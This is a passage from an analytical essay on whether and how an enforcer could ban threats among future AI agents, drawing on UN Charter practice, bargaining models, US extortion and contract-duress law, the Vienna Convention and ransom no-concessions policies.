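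Trump's threat to Iran that March was more explicit. He told NBC News there would be bombing if Iran did not make a deal over its nuclear programme. Iran complained to the Security Council, which took no action against the United States, a permanent member with a veto. In June, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States then told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. As in Kosovo, the official legal argument concerned the bombing rather than the earlier threat. That threat is hard to reconcile with the court's test, since refusing a deal is not an armed attack.

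In January 2026, the White House again raised the idea of acquiring Greenland and said that using the military was "always an option". Seven European leaders replied with a joint statement that invoked the Charter's principles of sovereignty and territorial integrity. Trump then threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him, but later ruled out force and dropped the tariffs. Seizing Greenland would plainly have been unlawful, but a tribunal might not have treated the White House's remark as a threat, because it set no deadline and didn't say what would trigger an attack. The tariff threat was much more specific, but Article 2(4) doesn't cover tariffs.

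### Why the ban coexists with deterrence

The court's test partly explains how the ban has coexisted with threats. A state that may lawfully fight off an invasion may also say in advance that it will, so deterrence of that kind never conflicted with the ban. But the test doesn't explain why so few governments objected to NATO's threats over Kosovo, or why nuclear powers can keep threatening responses that might be disproportionate. Each state is also the first to judge whether its own planned use of force would be lawful.

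Weak enforcement accounts for some of the rest. The Council cannot easily punish a permanent member, and smaller states may be afraid to accuse a powerful one. Yet governments can criticise a threat without enforcing anything, and the General Assembly can condemn one without facing a veto. If enforcement were the only problem, we would expect more condemnations that had no effect. Kleczkowska mentions other possible reasons for the silence. Threats often depend on intentions that outsiders can't observe. If war follows, states focus on the war, and if it doesn't, they are relieved and stop discussing the threat.

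The legal scholar Romana Sadurska defended some of this tolerance in a 1988 article, *Threats of Force*. She argued that a threat can be lawful even when the threatened force would not be. The ban is meant to limit the harm that force does, and a threat that settles a dispute without war may do much less harm. This explains why states care more about justifying force than justifying threats. But states haven't openly adopted her position. Kleczkowska finds that they have never denied that the ban exists, and that they invoke it when they are threatened. She concludes that the ban is "neither fully respected, nor discredited".

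The legality test would carry over most easily to a system with an enforcer stronger than every party. It might work better there, because the enforcer, rather than the agent making the threat, would decide whether the threatened force was lawful. The powers writing the treaty would still have to settle the questions the court left open, including whether an agent facing destruction may threaten something otherwise forbidden. If the enforcer could reliably guarantee their survival, they would have less reason to insist on that exception.

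The weak enforcement of the Charter's ban would, by definition, not carry over to a ban among AI agents, at least where the enforcer has both the evidence and a mandate to act. Enforcement could still be weak if a major power refused to sign without an exemption for itself.

Tolerating threats would lose much of its justification if an enforcer could stop most wars, because the case for tolerance depends on war being the alternative. Suppose that, without threats, 10 disputes in every 100 would end in war. If states may threaten force, they do so in 50 of the disputes; the target gives way in 46 of those, and the other 4 end in war. Tolerance then prevents 6 wars but leads to 46 concessions made under pressure. If an enforcer stopped nine wars out of ten, there would be 1 war without threats and 0.4 with them, so tolerance would prevent only 0.6 of a war. Targets would also give way less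 often, since they could expect protection, but any concessions they still made would do very little to prevent war. And if allowing threats led to many more confrontations, tolerance could cause more wars than it prevented, with or without an enforcer.

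## Whether a ban disarms the weak

A ban on threats might mostly help agents that are already strong. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Weak parties often have little that stronger ones need, so their only means of pressure is to impose costs.
2. Strong parties can gain by refusing to deal, because they lose less than the other side when talks fail.
3. A ban on threats removes the power to impose costs but leaves the power to refuse.
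4. Bargains under the ban will therefore preserve the existing distribution of wealth and power.

Suppose a weak agent, W, and a strong agent, S, can produce 100 units by working together. Alone, W would produce 10 and S would produce 50, so a deal adds 40. If they split the extra 40 equally, W gets 30 and S gets 70. Now suppose W can sabotage S's equipment, and S would give W 20 units to prevent this even if they had no deal to work together. Without a deal, each would then have 30, so splitting the extra 40 equally gives each of them 50. A ban on such threats would reduce W's share from 50 to 30.

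Under the ban, S might get more than 70. If it can bind itself to a final offer, W will accept anything above 10. Many definitions of a threat don't cover such an offer, because S is only refusing to work with W on other terms.

### Strikes, protests and small deterrents

Strikes and boycotts support the objection less than they seem to. Strikers withhold their labour and boycotters withhold their custom, so both are refusing to deal, just as S does. They lose this power only if the rule treats joint refusals more harshly than refusals by a single party. The expectation test would do this, because it prohibits most strikes but lets an employer refuse a raise that nobody expected.

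But refusing to cooperate works only for people whose cooperation is worth something. Forethought describes a world after artificial general intelligence in which human labour no longer has economic value. Workers in that world would gain nothing by striking, and disruption might be their only remaining leverage.

A ban is more likely to catch civil disobedience. Protesters who block a road until the government repeals a law are deliberately breaking the law, so even a narrow rule against threatening forbidden acts would cover them. Neyman's night watchman would leave minor offences to national governments, but the protesters may be trying to pressure that same government. Forethought credits protest, strikes, persuasion and movement-building with great progress against discrimination and cruelty. If an enforcer had suppressed all unlawful pressure two centuries ago, some of those injustices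 might have lasted longer.

Secession is harder to classify. A region that threatens to leave unless it gets more autonomy is threatening to end a relationship, but it would take territory that the state also claims. One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* asks what the night watchman would do if a regional group tried to secede after the state began a genocide against it. Neyman's list of duties covers the genocide but doesn't settle whether the region may leave. If the enforcer stops both sides from fighting and existing borders stand, the state can keep the region by waiting.

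A small state with a few nuclear weapons would lose less from a ban if the enforcer reliably stopped invasions, since deterring invasion is the weapons' main purpose. It could still lose influence in other disputes. Suppose a larger neighbour dams a river that both countries use. The enforcer might have no mandate to intervene, and the neighbour would no longer have to fear escalation.

### Strikers and the American law of extortion

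The Hobbs Act, a US federal law, defines extortion as obtaining someone's property with their consent through the "wrongful use of actual or threatened force, violence, or fear". An employer who raises pay to end a strike acts partly out of fear of losing business, so the law relies on the word "wrongful" to distinguish strikes from extortion.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Enmons* (1973). Prosecutors said that members and officials of unions striking against a power company had shot at three transformers, drained the oil from another and blown up a substation to win a better contract. The Court held, five to four, that the Hobbs Act didn't cover this. The majority reasoned that any violence used to get property is wrongful, so the word "wrongful" in the Act would be redundant unless it referred to what the person obtains. Violence is therefore extortion under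 the Act only if the person using it has no lawful claim to the property.

Union officials who demand personal payoffs have no such claim, and neither do workers who force an employer to pay for work it doesn't want. Congress had passed the Act largely to stop New York drivers who waylaid out-of-town trucks and charged them to enter the city, sometimes without doing any work. By contrast, the power company's workers wanted higher pay for work the company needed. Their sabotage was still a crime under state law.

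The majority based its ruling on the Act's wording and history, on the principle that courts should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and on a reluctance to have the federal government police strikes. The ruling protected the side that is usually weaker in a wage dispute, but the majority didn't give that as a reason. The dissenters thought the sabotage was plainly extortion, though they agreed that an ordinary strike is not. The Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting the broader reading of the Act, and the main union federation supported the narrower one. Critics of a later bill complained that it would write the ruling into statute, and a document in the Reagan Library contains a reply to them.

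The majority also cited a New York case in which picketing to organise workers was lawful, even if it could ruin the employer, but became extortion once someone demanded a payoff to call it off.

An enforcer could apply a similar test and ask whether an agent has a legitimate claim to what it demands, but agents dividing star systems would have no law on which to base the answer. Although no contract entitled the strikers to higher pay when the sabotage took place, the U.S. Supreme Court could call their aim legitimate because American law already recognised bargaining over wages. Without such a law, W could threaten S to get a "fair" 50 units, and S could threaten W to keep a "fair" 70. Exempting peaceful refusals such as strikes would be safer than exempting violence in a good cause.

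### Economic pressure at the Vienna conference

Unlike the unions, which wanted a narrow definition of extortion, some weaker states have wanted a broad definition of coercion in international law. In 1968 and 1969, delegates from 110 countries met in Vienna to codify the law of treaties. They agreed that a treaty is void if one side obtained it by unlawful force. *The Nullity of Treaties Imposed by Unlawful Coercion, in Historical Perspective* (Yáñez-Barnuevo, 2022) traces this rule to the Kellogg–Briand Treaty of 1928 and the UN Charter.

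Nineteen states proposed that "force" should include any "economic or political pressure". They withdrew the proposal after strong opposition from the United States and other powers, according to the State Department's account in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971). Most members of a sub-committee of AALCO, an Asian–African legal organisation, also favoured adding economic and political pressure to the draft article, though the Japanese member preferred to leave it unchanged.

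The conference settled for a separate declaration, which the United Nations (1969) circulated to its members. In it, the delegates condemned pressure "in any form, whether military, political, or economic" when a state uses it to coerce another over a treaty. In 1970, the General Assembly recalled a duty to refrain from economic coercion aimed at a state's independence or territory. But the article on void treaties still covered only force.

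Rich countries had an obvious interest in keeping economic pressure lawful. The American delegation also had a less selfish reason. It mainly wanted to define the grounds for voiding a treaty precisely and prevent spurious claims. If economic pressure were enough to void a treaty, a government that regretted a bargain could often cite the other side's wealth as evidence of pressure.

Weaker countries can use economic pressure too. In *The Arab Oil Embargo and United States Pressure Against Chile*, Brosche calls economic warfare "a game that all can play". A ban that protected Chile from American pressure could also have stopped oil exporters from pressuring richer countries.

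### When the strong can threaten more cheaply

Suppose instead that S has the credible threat and can make W pay 20 even without a deal. W would have to pay partly out of what it already owns, so its outside option falls to −10. The table compares the possibilities, assuming the two sides always split the gains from a deal equally.

| Who can make a credible threat | W without a deal | S without a deal | W's share of the 100 | S's share of the 100 |
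|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Only W | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Only S | −10 | 70 | 10 | 90 |
| Both | 10 | 50 | 30 | 70 |

If W can extract w units and S can extract s, W's share of the deal is 30 + w − s. A complete ban returns it to 30, so W gains from the ban whenever S could have extracted more than W.

We have good reason to expect threats to favor the stronger agent in many cases. A strong agent can usually do the same damage with a smaller share of its resources, and it is more likely to survive retaliation. It may also deal with many weak agents, so carrying out one threat can frighten the rest. NATO's threats against Yugoslavia and Donald Trump's threat to bomb Iran both came from the stronger side.

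But a strong party also has more to lose. In Schelling's example of the two cars, the owner of an expensive car is at a disadvantage if the other driver hardly minds a dent. Technology could increase the weaker party's advantage. Neyman worries that if many people have access to powerful AI, small groups could commit major acts of bioterrorism. A ban would then take much leverage from otherwise weak parties, though few people would want them to keep it. If a few powers controlled the best AI systems, the weak would probably gain more from the ban.

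Some of the weakest parties would lose nothing under a ban, because they cannot make threats anyway. Forethought points out that chickens cannot organise or strike, and that people could design digital minds never to complain. But other agents could threaten to hurt chickens or such minds to get concessions from someone who cares about them.

### What replaces war

The prospect of war affects states' bargains even when nobody mentions it. A commenter on Neyman's proposal suggests that if the night watchman ruled out war, states on Earth could fall back on existing property rights when they failed to reach a deal. That fallback would be clear for most states, but one that had recently lost territory would have to accept the loss or buy the land back.

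Unclaimed resources have no existing division to preserve. Suppose S and W want to divide 100 star systems that nobody owns. If whoever reached a system first could keep it, S would get 70 and W would get 10, and they would ruin the other 20 in their hurry. The outcome of their negotiations depends on the rule that applies if they fail to agree.

| Rule if they fail to agree | W without a deal | S without a deal | W's share | S's share |
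|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to arrive keeps the system | 10 | 70 | 20 | 80 |
| Nobody may take any | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Division by population, if W has four times as many people | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

All three rules prevent fighting, but W's share ranges from 20 to 80. The second rule gives W a veto, which is worth less if W needs the resources sooner than S does.

Neyman would begin with something close to the second rule, because the night watchman would stop premature claims to space. He imagines a treaty from 1700 in which England gave the other major powers its parts of Canada in return for the whole galaxy outside the Earth. He would consider that treaty illegitimate today, because those powers could not speak for future people and did not understand what they were giving up. He has no detailed plan for later opening space to claims.

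Another reader thinks this precaution is unnecessary, because the rest of the world almost completely ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands between them. But other countries were able to ignore it because they could send their own ships and defend them. An enforcer that protected every recorded claim would stop rivals from challenging claims this way, so an early claim could last much longer than it would in a world with wars.

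According to the comment about the last resort, major powers might reject any replacement that left them worse off than they expected to be without the night watchman. They could probably compromise if the gains from cooperation were large enough, but they might have to settle some very difficult questions at the start, many of which Neyman wants to leave until people are wiser.

### Possible remedies

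A ban can make the parties richer overall and still harm the weaker one. Suppose only the weaker party, W, can make a credible threat against the stronger party, S. When threats are allowed, each side would get 50, but each loses an average of 10 to failed threats and ends up with 40. A ban prevents that loss but leaves W with 30 and S with 70. S would have to give W 10 to make W as well off as before the ban, and could give up to 30 without becoming worse off itself.

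The treaty could do this by setting fair starting shares. If it guaranteed W 20 units and S 40 whenever talks failed, an equal split of the remaining gains would give W 40 and S 60. W would lose nothing from the ban, and S would gain 20. But if the shares depended on how much damage each party could do, agents would have a reason to exaggerate their weapons or build more before the negotiations. Shares based on population or need would avoid this problem, but strong parties would accept them only if they valued peace enough.

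Arbitration would change what happens when talks fail. If W expected an arbitrator to give it 40, S could not make W accept less by refusing a deal. This works only if S cannot refuse arbitration too. Under an early draft of the Vienna Convention, states disputing a treaty had to choose a peaceful way of settling the matter. According to the U.S. Senate document, the draft left open whether a state could end the treaty anyway if the states could not agree on a method. The final text includes procedures for judicial settlement, arbitration and conciliation.

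One reader of Neyman's proposal notes that powerful parties have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when some were available, and isn't sure that AI judges would be better. An arbitrator that only enforced existing property rights would also do little for agents that started with almost nothing.

A right to collective refusal requires less trust in a judge. Suppose S has a project worth 100 if ten workers join, 98 if only nine join, and nothing if none do. The workers have no other income. If nine have already agreed, the tenth adds only 2, and splitting that equally with S gives the worker 1. If each worker bargains as if the other nine had already agreed, the ten get 10 in total. If they bargain as a group and can all refuse together, an equal split of the 100 gives them 50, or 5 each.

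Collective refusal is a good candidate for exemption from a ban because it gives the workers leverage without destroying anything. It doesn't help workers whom S can replace with machines, though. A general right to refuse collectively would also let several strong agents combine against a weak one, for example by refusing to sell it energy. The parties could limit the right to agents below a certain size, but they would then have to decide how to count an agent that can copy itself.

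Periodic revision could correct shares that have become unfair. Documents from the Vienna conference (United Nations, 1971) show that many treaties run for a fixed period, such as five or ten years. Under four conventions on the law of the sea, any party could ask for a revision after five years, but the General Assembly would decide how to respond. The Vienna Convention lets states end some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances, but it excludes treaties that establish a boundary. A similar exclusion for star systems would protect the most valuable early claims from revision.

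If the old shares stay in force when the parties can't agree on a revision, whoever benefits from them can block any change. Neyman's requirement that the major powers agree before anyone amends the night watchman's duties could cause the same problem if the shares were among those duties. If the whole treaty expires instead, agents will want weapons ready for that date. Majority voting avoids both problems, but Forethought warns that a majority could then ban things that only a minority values highly.

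The parties could make the ban on force permanent but divide unclaimed resources in stages, with most of space closed until a later round. A party that did badly in the first round would then have another chance without needing to threaten anyone. But later rounds could be harder to settle. Forethought notes that some people who would be satisfied with fairly modest resources today could want much more once they are very rich.

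## Making threats unprofitable by punishment or annulment

An agent that profits from threats has an incentive to make them even if a treaty forbids them. An enforcer can remove the profit by punishing the agent, giving its targets reasons not to pay, or annulling the payments it receives.

### The profit from a threat

As the data centre example showed, A can profit from sending the same threat to many agents even if most of them refuse. Suppose again that it has bound itself to carry out the threat against any that do. Each target pays with probability y, and A then gains G. If the target refuses, carrying out the threat costs A an amount C. With probability d, the enforcer discovers the threat and imposes a penalty F, whether or not the target paid. A's average profit per threat is

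yG − (1 − y)C − dF.

If G is 100, y is 0.4 and C is 20, A gains an average of 40 per threat from targets that pay and loses an average of 12 on those that refuse, for a profit of 28 before penalties. If the enforcer catches one threat in ten, the penalty must exceed 280 to make threats unprofitable. But if A has only 200 to lose, the expected penalty is at most 20, and A still makes at least 8 per threat.

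In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), the economist George Stigler uses the same approximation, treating a one in ten chance of a $1,000 fine as an expected punishment of $100. Larger fines seem to deter crime cheaply because they need no extra police, but once the penalty reaches everything A owns, the enforcer can deter A further only by raising the chance of catching it, in this case to more than 14 per cent. A could also make its threats through a subagent that owns almost nothing, so the enforcer would have to hold A liable for what its subagents do.

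Stigler points out that frequent offenders are more likely to be caught at least once. If each threat has a one in ten chance of being punished, an agent that makes ten threats has a 65 per cent chance of being punished at least once. This gives criminals a reason to attempt a few very profitable crimes instead of many small ones, and an AI agent that could lose everything on its first conviction would have the same reason to prefer one very large threat.

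Lowering the standard of proof would catch more threats, but it would also punish more innocent agents. Stigler warns that this weakens deterrence, because an agent that may be penalised anyway has less to lose by making a threat. Suppose the enforcer wrongly penalises A in 4 per cent of the cases where A threatens nobody. A then loses 8 on average when it makes no threat, so making a threat leaves it 16 better off than making none, instead of 8.

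### Five places to intervene

The enforcer could punish A for issuing the threat, as in the calculation above, or only for carrying it out. It could also block the harm, compensate targets that refuse, or punish targets that pay. The last three measures all work by reducing y. With these numbers, A loses money once fewer than one target in six pays.

How far y falls depends on what the targets stand to lose. Suppose their losses from an executed threat are spread evenly between 0 and about 167. Then 40 per cent of them would lose more than the 100 that A demands, which is why 40 per cent pay. The table compares several measures, and its last column counts harms among threats that A has already sent.

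| Measure | Targets that pay | A's profit per threat | Harms per 100 threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 28 | 60 |
| Penalty of 200 for issuing, one in ten caught | 40% | 8 | 60 |
| Penalty of 200 for carrying out, one in ten caught | 40% | 16 | 60 |
| Enforcer blocks 28% of attempts | 17% | 0 | 60 |
| Enforcer covers 28% of the loss of targets that refuse | 17% | 0 | 83 |
| Expected fine of 39 on targets that pay | 17% | 0 | 83 |

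Blocking and compensation have the same effect on a target's decision, because each reduces what the target expects to lose by refusing. But compensation doesn't stop A from carrying out its threats, so when more targets refuse, the harms rise from 60 to 83 in every 100 threats. Compensation and fines on payment therefore reduce the total harm only if agents respond by making at least 28 per cent fewer threats. With blocking, the stopped attempts cancel out the harm from the extra refusals.

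A could respond to these measures by demanding less. If the enforcer blocks 28 per cent of attempts, a demand of 50 still earns A about 21 per threat. To make every demand unprofitable, the enforcer would have to block 88 per cent of attempts or cover 88 per cent of the losses. Fines on payment are harder to avoid by demanding less, since a fixed fine discourages small payments as much as large ones. An expected fine of about 71 would be enough to make every demand unprofitable.

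Compensation has other problems. No sum replaces an archive that B values for its own sake, and two agents could stage an attack and share the money. A fund that also reimbursed targets for paying would encourage payment. Fines on payment penalize the victim to deter the threatener. They also give a victim that has paid a reason to hide it, so A could demand more by threatening to reveal the payment. Some governments still forbid certain ransom payments, hoping to deter kidnappers.

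Punishing A only for carrying out threats leaves it more profit than punishing every threat, if the enforcer catches the same share of each. To make threats unprofitable, the enforcer would have to catch more than 23 per cent of the threats A carries out, compared with 14 per cent of all threats if it punished every one. That could still be easier, because a wiped archive is more noticeable than a private message. But punishing only the threats A carries out does little to deter threats that nearly always succeed. If 95 per cent of targets paid, A would make an average of 84 per threat even if it lost 200 every time it carried one out.

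### Marginal deterrence

Heavy penalties for issuing threats create a further problem. Stigler points out that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. The law has to punish the larger crime more severely to discourage it, which economists call marginal deterrence. If A forfeits everything it owns by sending a threat, it has nothing more to lose by wiping the archive.

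Suppose A has not bound itself, but would gain 15 by wiping an archive after a refusal, because the news would frighten other targets. The enforcer catches one offender in ten and can take at most 200 from it. If sending the threat carries no penalty, wiping the archive adds an expected loss of 20, so A backs down. If sending the threat carries a penalty of 100, the enforcer can add only 100 more for wiping, which is an expected loss of 10, so A wipes the archive. With these numbers, a threat becomes credible once the penalty for sending it exceeds 50.

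Weiss (2021) goes further in *The Robber Wants to Be Punished*, claiming that harsher punishment for threats leads to more threats and more robberies. A robber who will be punished for the threat anyway has less to lose by carrying it out, so victims have more reason to believe him. The effect depends on punishment having a ceiling. If the enforcer could always add a large enough penalty for carrying out the threat, it could punish the threat itself severely without making it credible.

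In *Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions*, the legal scholars Levmore and Porat accept that such a ceiling exists and weigh four aims against one another. A high penalty for making threats discourages people from making them. A large gap between that penalty and the penalty for carrying out a threat discourages escalation. It also makes threats harder to believe, so victims refuse and threats become less profitable. The fourth aim is to make the threatener's promise to stop harder to believe. If the law punishes a second demand only lightly, victims will expect one and have less reason to pay the first. Levmore and Porat urge caution about this idea. An enforcer that adopted it would leave any victim who paid anyway open to repeated demands.

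All of this assumes that A still has a choice after the target refuses. In the original archive example, A would lose a deposit of 6 if it left the archive alone and would spend 5 wiping it. An expected penalty of 20 for wiping would make A give up the deposit. But if A knew about the penalty beforehand, it could deposit 26 instead, and the penalty would then add to the damage without saving the archive. If A set up an automatic switch that it couldn't turn off, no penalty of any size could save the archive after the target refused.

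A penalty for carrying out the threat can still discourage A from binding itself. But for agents that can bind themselves, it makes more sense to punish the binding directly, by penalising A when it arms the switch and cancelling most of the penalty if it disarms the switch in time. For agents that can't bind themselves, most of the punishment should come only when they carry out a threat. An enforcer that doesn't know which kind of agent it faces has to compromise between the two approaches.

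Preventing agents from binding themselves to carry out threats might make some penalties unnecessary. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models a threatener that can't commit to carrying out its threat after a refusal, or to sparing the victim after a payment. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, the threat fails, as A's did before it made its deposit. If the threatener would benefit from carrying it out, success depends on whether it can repeat the threat after being paid. An enforcer that dismantled private commitment devices would therefore stop threats like A's, but not threats from an agent that had learned to enjoy wiping archives.

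### Taking back the gain

The enforcer could annul the payment instead. If it recovers 80 per cent of what A takes, A's average income falls from 40 to 8 per threat. Refusals still cost A 12 per threat, so A loses 4. Any recovery above 70 per cent would make the threat unprofitable. A's lack of other assets matters less here, provided A hasn't already spent the payment, because the enforcer takes only what A received.

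But to recover 80 per cent of the gains, the enforcer would have to find most of the threats that succeed. If it found only one in ten, annulment would reduce A's profit from 28 to 24, whereas the penalty of 200 would reduce it to 8. The enforcer might find more of these threats under annulment, because victims could get their money back by reporting them.

Expecting a refund also makes targets more willing to pay. Suppose A raises its demand to 500, and both sides expect the enforcer to return 400 to the target. Paying then costs the target 100 and brings A 100, as before, so 40 per cent of targets pay and A makes 28 again. This would work only against targets that could raise 500.

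If the enforcer confiscated the 80 per cent instead of returning it, A could not get around the rule so easily. A demand of 100 would still cost the target 100 but would bring A only 20. A's best demand would be about 33, and A would earn little more than 1 per threat. But victims would then lose their reason to report. The enforcer could return part of the money, or pay a reporting reward that didn't grow with the size of the demand.

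### Duress in contracts and treaties

Contract law already lets victims cancel some agreements made under threat, through the doctrine of duress. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, a contract is voidable, meaning the victim may cancel or keep it, if an "improper threat" induced the victim to agree and left no reasonable alternative. A threat to commit a crime is plainly improper, but courts have had more trouble deciding whether threats to break a contract or stop trading are.

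The economist David Friedman, in *Should Contracts Made Under Duress be Enforceable?*, explains the doctrine with a mugger who demands $100 for his victim's life. The victim has no cash and offers a cheque. If the law lets the victim stop payment later, the mugger may refuse the cheque, or take it, kill the victim anyway and cash it before the bank finds out. Enforcing such cheques would make the victim safer, but it would also make mugging more profitable and therefore more common.

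Under Article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by coercing the person negotiating for the state, such as by blackmailing an ambassador or threatening the ambassador's family. Article 52 covers threats against the state itself and contains the rule on unlawful force that the Vienna conference adopted. German leaders had used both kinds of pressure in March 1939, when they kept the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, in Berlin through the night, threatening to bomb Prague, until he signed his country over to German protection.

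An AI agent could face either kind of pressure. Agent A might threaten to delete the subagent that negotiates for agent B, or tamper with it so that it agrees to anything. A rule modelled on Article 51 would annul the resulting agreement even if the terms seemed reasonable and B itself was never in danger. If A instead threatened B's archive, a rule modelled on Article 52 would annul whatever B conceded to save it.

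Article 52 does not void every treaty signed under military pressure. If a country defeats an invader in lawful self-defence and imposes peace terms, the invader can't escape them by claiming it was coerced. Without this exception, the losing side could cancel its promises once the winning army left, which would make many wars harder to end. Applying the exception requires knowing who used force lawfully, and the two sides of a war rarely agree on that.

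Treaties that fall under either article are void rather than voidable, so the victim can't choose to keep them in force. This protects the victim in one respect, because if B could confirm a coerced agreement, A would have a reason to threaten B again until it did. Under a rule like Article 52, B would be bound only if it signed a new agreement once it was free from the threat. The convention also forbids a victim to keep the favourable parts of a coerced treaty and drop the rest. The victim can ask for the earlier position to be restored as far as possible, but the coercing state can't.

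### Can annulment hurt the victim?

*The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2003) argues that the law of duress often harms the people it is supposed to protect. It considers a seller who signs a contract, then faces higher costs and threatens not to deliver unless the buyer pays more.

For example, suppose a buyer has agreed to pay 100 for a machine it values at 150. The seller's cost of making the machine has since risen from an expected 90 to 130. If the seller refuses to deliver, a court will make it pay the buyer 10, which is less than the 50 the buyer would gain from delivery. The seller loses 30 by delivering at the old price and 10 by breaking the contract, so its threat not to deliver is credible. The buyer would do better to pay anything up to 140 than to accept the damages, and the seller needs at least 120 to deliver. If they settle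 on 130, the buyer gains 20 and the seller breaks even.

If the court will annul the price increase, the seller will break the contract instead of asking for more, and each side will be 10 worse off than under the new price. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar conclude that courts should enforce the new price whenever the threat was credible. They think it is a mistake to ask whether the victim had a reasonable alternative, since a buyer with a better alternative would not have given in.

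Mistakes by the court don't necessarily change this. If there is a 20 per cent chance of the court missing a real rise in the seller's costs and annulling the increase, the seller will ask for an increase of at least 25 instead of 20. The buyer will also accept a larger increase, because it has the same chance of getting the money back, so the two can still agree. Wrongly upholding an increase does more damage, because sellers whose costs haven't risen may demand more in the hope of fooling the court.

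In a later article, *Credible Coercion* (2004), Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar extend the argument to coercion in general. Annulment can help the victim if the threat was not credible, or if the prospect of annulment deters people from making threats. Otherwise, the stronger party will carry out the threat instead of accepting a deal that the law won't enforce.

In the archive example, B loses 30 if it pays and 100 if A wipes the archive. Suppose B would always pay if payments were final, and A would wipe the archive whenever it expected the enforcer to annul the payment. An annulment rule would then help targets only if it prevented more than 70 per cent of threats. If A committed itself to the threat before the rule existed, the rule would come too late to prevent the threat, and B could no longer save the archive by paying.

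But the seller's costs rose because of an outside event, so annulling the higher price can't prevent the threat from arising. A, by contrast, created its own reason to wipe the archive, and might not have created it if it had expected to keep nothing. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar acknowledge that their argument is weaker when a party can make its own threat credible, for instance by inflating its own costs, and suggest that courts could refuse to enforce the resulting deals. Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015), in *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress*, would let victims cancel commitments they made because the other party had invested in a threat solely to transfer wealth, as A did with its deposit.

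Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar also suggest that a court could enforce a price increase only up to what the seller needs to break even, which is 20 in the example. This cap also separates the two cases, because A doesn't need any payment to break even. Wiping the archive would cost A 5, and leaving it alone would cost nothing. If the enforcer ignored the deposit, the cap would annul the whole payment.

The objection matters less if the enforcer can also block at least 70 per cent of attempts, because B then has no reason to pay 30 for safety. A's device might also be so simple that it switches itself off for good when the payment arrives, in which case the enforcer could return the money and B would lose nothing. But A would soon learn to build devices that waited until the payment was final, or that rearmed themselves if the enforcer took it back.

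Annulment is safest where the enforcer announces it before agents commit themselves to threats and can block most of the threatened harm. Where a threat is already in place and the enforcer can't stop it, letting the target pay and punishing the threatener afterwards could leave the target better off. But the enforcer would then have to tolerate some payments that encourage the next threat.

### Concessions that nobody can return

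Some concessions cannot be reversed. B might delete its only copy of a rival program, let A launch first towards an unclaimed star system, or run A's calculations on computers that B needed that day. The enforcer could order A to pay for the loss, but only if A has assets, and the same limit weakens punishment. If the enforcer relied on annulment, A would also have a reason to demand irreversible concessions instead of money.

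Annulment is also difficult when a threat extracts a secret. If A makes B reveal its source code, A will still know the code afterward unless the enforcer can inspect and edit A's memory. In a blackmail case, the enforcer can make the blackmailer return the money, but the blackmailer still knows the secret, and the victim may have to reveal it to bring the claim. Shavell (1993), in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, defends punishing blackmailers because people can then act freely without worrying that they will have to pay to keep lawful but embarrassing facts quiet. Annulment gives people less of this freedom, especially if most victims would rather lose the money than complain.

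Annulment also does nothing about harm that has already happened. In the original model, 60 of every 100 targets refuse and suffer the harm, and A receives nothing from them that the enforcer could take back. Those targets need compensation from A or from a common fund. If A wants the harm for its own sake, or values the fear it causes more than the payments, the only remaining options are blocking and punishment.

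Finally, agents that regret a fair bargain may claim they made it under duress. If the enforcer wrongly annuls one honest sale in ten, and the seller can't recover what it delivered, the seller must charge about 11 per cent more to break even, so honest buyers pay for the false claims. Some agents would also stop trading with partners that might plausibly accuse them of threats, and very powerful agents would be the easiest to accuse.

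Asking whether the claimant had a reasonable alternative won't remove many false claims, since almost anyone who made a bad bargain can say there was no better one. Requiring proof that the other party threatened an act on the enforcer's list of prohibitions would help more. A short deadline for complaints would also prevent an agent from waiting to see whether the bargain turned out well, but a real victim may not dare to complain while still under threat. B could instead lodge a sealed complaint when it paid and open it once the archive was safe. An opportunistic agent might lodge one with every contract it signed, so the enforcer would need to charge a fee for each complaint or penalise false ones.

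## What ransom bans and no-concessions policies have achieved

Governments have tried for decades to make threats unprofitable by discouraging payment. Some refuse to pay ransoms themselves, and a few have tried to stop families and companies from paying. If fewer targets pay, kidnappers can expect to earn less and have less reason to kidnap.

The United States has officially refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since March 1973. That month, the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded the release of several prisoners, including Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said publicly that the government would not give in to blackmail. Within hours, the group killed both diplomats and a Belgian official.

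Jenkins (2018), in a paper for the research organisation RAND titled *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, gives three reasons why a no-concessions policy might not deter anyone. Kidnappers may not know about it. They may not believe it, especially because the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to free hostages in Lebanon. Or they may not care, because they want publicity or expect someone else to pay.

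The American policy has never bound private payers. In 2015, President Obama confirmed that the government would not prosecute families for paying ransoms. In a law journal comment, Clendenin argues that the policy is ineffective as long as companies keep paying with their insurers' support. Jenkins found 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in a terrorism database, 118 of them by unknown perpetrators. He thinks most of these perpetrators were criminal gangs, which don't care whether a government or a family pays.

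### Whether refusal reduces kidnapping

The raw numbers show no clear effect. The database lists 78 kidnappings of Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the 2000s. Over the whole period, Americans were the most frequent foreign targets in Jenkins's comparison, followed by the British, whose government also refuses to pay. But there may have been more Americans in dangerous places, and kidnappers might have taken even more of them if the U.S. government had paid.

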